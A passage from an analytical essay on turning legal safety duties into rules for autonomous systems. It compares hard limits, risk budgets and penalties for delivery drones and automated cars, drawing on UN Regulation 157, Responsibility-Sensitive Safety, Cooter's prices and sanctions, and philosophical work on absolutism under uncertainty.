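Defenders of hard limits can reply that a planned breach involves a second wrong. The legislature prohibited entry, and the operator accepted 50 entries to save 25,000 minutes without the authority to do so. Criminal law often draws a similar distinction. The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for US states, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A written budget is good evidence that the operator knew of the risk, and saving five minutes on a parcel is a poor justification for taking it. An operator who reasonably believed that the long route had no risk did not consciously disregard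 one.

This defence weakens once the operator has reason to doubt the model. Someone who knows that wind models usually leave something out and declines to estimate how much is also disregarding a risk. A fairer test is whether the operator knew of a safer alternative and rejected it for convenience. The operator fails this test for the 50 entries from the short route if the evidence showed that the long route was safer. The operator could have prevented the entries from the long route only by correcting the model or not flying.

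Suppose a planned breach counts as much as w unplanned ones. The hard limit is then preferable if r, the long route's true risk, is below 0.01w. If w is 2 and r is 2 per cent, all three encodings have the same weighted total, 200. Someone who gives planned breaches infinite weight would prefer the hard limit even if the long route led into the zone on half of all trips, which would mean accepting 5,000 unplanned entries to avoid 100 planned ones. Few people would accept this, so even someone who thinks planned breaches are worse needs evidence about r.

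### What the law demands

Some legal rules, known as strict liability rules, require an outcome regardless of care or bad luck. In Britain, section 89 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 makes it an offence to drive faster than the speed limit, and a driver with a faulty speedometer is still guilty. Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground even without proof of negligence. Under such rules a model error is no defence, although a court may punish the resulting breach less severely than a deliberate one.

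Other rules demand a way of acting, given reasonable assumptions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. They must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower car that cuts in ahead, the regulation defines the duty with a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

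v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the other car must hold its speed. If the car cuts in at 11 metres, the system still has to reduce the danger, but a collision does not breach this particular requirement. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes two models in the regulation that separate preventable motorway scenarios from the rest.

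The regulation supplies part of an environment model. Before changing lanes on an apparently empty road, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A motorcycle at 200 km/h is a missing transition in this model, but a system that changes lanes in front of it has still made the check that the law requires.

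The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that automated vehicles in Britain be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments will produce too little data, risks differ between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after the authorities have approved a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It calls an expectation of zero collisions unrealistic.

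International law is moving in the same direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving. It requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot bind anyone before late January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. Manufacturers could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly, so two of them might rely on different assumptions to meet the same legal standard.

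A third approach is to state a failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Under the accompanying guidance, this means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is based on a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, so the guidance allows one per ten million hours for all systems together and divides that among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

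The specification sets a probability budget with a horizon of one flight hour. It also sets a hard limit that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely an engineer calculates that failure to be. The hard limit offers some protection if the calculation is wrong.

Nobody can confirm a very low accident rate by testing alone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. They estimate that testing for this would take about 30 billion miles and would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They propose to use about 100,000 hours of recorded data instead, by proving the planning software safe and combining several sensor systems. This depends on the sensor systems failing independently, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming.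 A stated rate can therefore give as much false assurance as a promise of zero accidents.

### The duty of care as a list of assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules behind the following-distance formula, as an interpretation of tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it.

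RSS turns "reasonable care" into conditions a computer can check. It starts from five informal principles, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and avoiding a crash when it can be done without causing another. For each driving situation, engineers translate the relevant principles into limits on what each vehicle may do, such as the front car's maximum braking rate, and prove that no collision can happen if every vehicle stays within those limits.

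Hasuo describes the result as a contract. Each car may assume that the others behave responsibly, and must behave responsibly in return. If a crash happens anyway, only whoever broke the contract is liable. He compares the events that RSS leaves out, such as a comet stopping the car in front, to what lawyers call an act of God.

The contract determines who pays when the model does not cover what happened, but it does not reduce P(not C) in the earlier bound, P(V) ≤ P(not C). A legislature can declare that certain events are not breaches, so an absolute guarantee can hold for a legal duty even when it fails for the physical outcome. Manufacturers also gain a predictable standard, and investigators can compare a car's log with the limits after a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the numbers, which would bring the assumptions into public debate.

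Critics have found problems with both the numbers and the definitions in RSS. Koopman and colleagues point out that better tyres, upgraded brakes or even a driver's leg strength can let a car brake harder than the assumed maximum. Suppose the driver of such a car brakes for a child, and an automated car that kept the prescribed distance hits the braking car from behind. The driver in front did nothing wrong, but a court could still ask whether the automated car should have left more room. Koopman and colleagues also describe changes in road conditions that endanger cars even when all of them follow the rules. This undermines the hope of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that there would be no accidents if everyone obeyed RSS.

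*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) sets two tests for rules of this kind. A driver who follows the rules must never be at fault, and at least one party must be at fault in every accident. Without the second test, a rule that prohibited nothing would pass, because no one could be at fault under it. The braking example above appears to fail the second test unless the law treats hard braking as a fault.

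Roohi and colleagues also found a possible gap in the definition of the "blame time", which determines when a driver should have begun to react. The original definition uses the last moment at which the distance was still safe. If the distance is safe at every instant before noon and unsafe at noon, there is no last safe moment. They leave open whether this can happen under the other definitions. A programmer can fix such a gap with an update, but if it were in a statute, it could determine the outcome of a lawsuit before anyone amended the law.

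A more general objection is that a list settles in advance who bears the loss from events nobody foresaw. If the list is exhaustive, the injured person bears it, whereas a standard of "reasonable care" lets a court decide afterwards. Legislators can combine specific limits with a general standard. UN Regulation 157, for example, has a formula for cars that cut in but also prohibits unreasonable risk in general. Manufacturers then lose some predictability, because complying with the formula no longer settles every case.

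### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes two ways of attaching a cost to behaviour. A price is what someone pays for doing something permitted, such as parking in a paid space. A sanction is what someone suffers for doing something forbidden, such as parking in front of a fire station. Under a sanction, the cost jumps when someone crosses from permitted to forbidden behaviour. Small changes in a sanction therefore have little effect on what most people do, whereas small changes in a price can have a large effect.

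Cooter recommends sanctions when lawmakers know which behaviour they want but cannot accurately measure the harm caused by deviating from it. He recommends prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the behaviour is desirable.

The drone example supports the first recommendation. If a regulator charges the equivalent of 450 minutes per entry, every drone takes the short route and there are 100 breaches. At 550 minutes, every drone takes the long route and there are 10. A modest error in estimating the harm therefore changes the number of breaches tenfold, while a hard limit doesn't require that estimate.

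A price works better if trips differ in ways the regulator cannot observe. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 drones carry blood for emergency surgery, and saving 5 minutes on one of those trips is worth as much as saving 250 minutes on an ordinary one. With a charge of 1,000 minutes per entry, the expected charge on the short route is 10 minutes, so the drones carrying blood take the short route and those carrying parcels take the long one, with about 11 breaches in total. A hard limit could achieve this only with an exception for emergencies, which a designer would have to write into the shield and protect from abuse.

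Under a budget, the agent receives no penalty for breaches until the budget runs out, and after that it is not allowed to risk any more. Unless the reward reflects the urgency of each trip, the agent may use up the whole budget delivering parcels and have none left for delivering blood.

Strict liability for damage works much like a price in Cooter's analysis. An aircraft owner may fly but must pay for any damage the aircraft causes, so a penalty equal to the damage encodes this duty well. Such a penalty would encode a prohibition poorly, because an agent that maximises reward treats every finite penalty as a price.

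People can make the same substitution. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The study was small, and companies may respond differently from parents, but it suggests that a regulator who publishes a permitted rate of violation should check whether operators begin to treat the rate as an entitlement.

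### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Philosophers have asked whether an absolute prohibition can give coherent guidance about risk. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting him will stop him. An absolutist moral theory forbids killing an innocent person but may allow killing an attacker, and nobody is certain whether the skier intends the avalanche.

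If the theory forbids shooting whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, it will forbid almost everything, because few actions are free of such risk. The theory could instead permit shooting when the probability of innocence is below some threshold. Suppose two skiers are on different slopes, each with a probability of innocence just below the threshold. The theory permits shooting each of them. But the probability that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so the theory appears to forbid shooting both.

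A drone operator faces the same problem. If the law permits any flight with a risk of at most 1 per cent, it permits each of 100 flights on the short route, although the chance of at least one entry across all 100 is 63 per cent. Carrying a risk budget forward from step to step limits the total risk within one flight but not across a fleet.

Even an absolute shield can involve a probability threshold, because its designer has to decide which transitions to include in the model. A designer who leaves out a gust because its probability is only one in ten million is applying a threshold to that transition, and leaving out thousands of rare events may add up to a substantial total risk.

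In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that an absolutist can consider the risk to each person separately and need not add up risks to different people. For drones, this suggests a limit on the risk to each airport. Such a limit helps when each flight passes a different airport, but the risks from repeated flights past the same airport still add up.

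Lawmakers have another reply that moral philosophers don't, because they can choose the unit to which a threshold applies. The contradiction arises only if the same threshold applies both to single actions and to combinations of them. Aircraft certification applies its threshold to one failure condition over one average flight hour. That choice is partly arbitrary, and more flying will still bring more accidents, but engineers know what they have to show.

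An absolutist could also read the prohibition as a limit on acceptable reasons. The operator would have to choose the route with the lowest estimated risk of entry and could consider time only to decide between equally safe routes. This rule still forbids accepting a higher risk of entry to save time, and it does not require any route to be free of risk. But taken literally, it would force a drone to fly for an extra hour to reduce the risk by one in a billion. A workable rule would have to ignore such tiny differences, which brings back a threshold, though a less troubling one.

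### Audits, lost service and false assurance

If the law allows the operator to weigh time against entries, the choice also depends on how harmful an entry is. Let L be the harm from one unplanned entry, measured in minutes of delivery time. The long route is then better if

L × (0.01w − r) > 5.

With w = 1 and r = 0.1 per cent, this holds if an entry does more harm than the loss of 556 minutes. If a planned entry counts double (w = 2), the threshold falls to 263 minutes. If r is at least 0.01w, the short route is better however harmful an entry is. Under an outright prohibition, the saved minutes don't count, so the choice depends only on how r compares with 0.01w.

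These figures assume that the operator never learns from a breach. A hard limit makes learning easy because its model predicts no entries, so a single confirmed entry shows that the model failed to cover the flight. An operator who grounds the drones after the first entry will have at most one breach, instead of an expected 10 or 200. The first entry comes on average at trip 1,000 if the long route's risk is 0.1 per cent, and at trip 50 if it is 2 per cent.

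An operator with a budget expects 50 breaches and sees about 55. Random variation typically moves the total by about seven, so the total does not reveal the error. To detect it, the operator has to record the route of every breach and treat any breach from the long route as proof that the model is wrong. With a penalty below 500 minutes, no drone flies the long route, so the operator gets no evidence about it.

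After an entry, the operator can correct the model, but an absolute shield computed from the corrected model no longer permits the long route. If the first entry came after 999 trips without one, the long route is almost certainly still safer than the short one, because a risk of 1 per cent would produce that many clean trips in a row only once in about 23,000 cases. After only 49 clean trips, the operator cannot tell which route is safer, since a risk of 1 per cent would produce that record 61 per cent of the time.

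Other people may also rely on the guarantee of zero entries. Suppose the airport has a radar that makes 80 per cent of entries harmless, but switches it off because the operator has guaranteed that there will be none. All 10 entries under the hard limit are then dangerous. Under the budget, the airport expects entries and keeps the radar on, so only 11 of the 55 are dangerous. The false guarantee has removed nearly all of the hard limit's advantage. If the operator keeps the hard limit but tells the airport that the model may be wrong, the radar stays on and the number of dangerous entries falls to 2.

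### Matching the encoding to the demand

A hard limit fits best where the law prescribes conduct under stated assumptions. The designer can copy those assumptions, such as the ones about the approaching vehicle in UN Regulation 157, into the environment model and prove that the system always acts as the law requires. The guarantee can still fail if the sensors misread the situation. But an event outside the legal assumptions does not put the system in breach, so the most troublesome kind of model error matters much less.

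If the law states a failure rate, a budget is the natural encoding, but the operator has to leave room for model error. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.5 per cent per trip and the long route's true risk is 0.1 per cent. The operator can then send only 44 per cent of the drones along the short route, which means a planned budget of 0.44 per cent. In practice the true risk is unknown, so the operator should deduct a cautious upper estimate of it from the permitted rate. If that estimate exceeds the permitted rate, even a planned budget of zero does not ensure compliance.

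A penalty is appropriate where the harm is measurable and payment settles the matter, as with compensation for a broken roof. It is unsuitable where the law also protects something the operator cannot pay for, such as a person's life.

A hard limit is better for a strict prohibition if the model contains a risk-free action and the evidence suggests that this action is actually safer than the alternatives. The operator should also publish an estimate of the model's chance of failure and stop after the first breach. If every action carries some risk even in the model, the hard limit keeps every drone on the ground. That may be right around a nuclear power station, but it is a severe restriction for protecting an empty field.

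Legislators can avoid this dilemma by judging the system separately from each breach. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a vehicle as driving legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), an infraction includes anything that would be an offence if a person did it. Each instance of speeding is therefore still an infraction, but a vehicle with a small risk of speeding can qualify for the road. Parliament has in effect adopted a chance constraint without stating the probability or the horizon, so a manufacturer cannot yet calculate whether a vehicle meets it.
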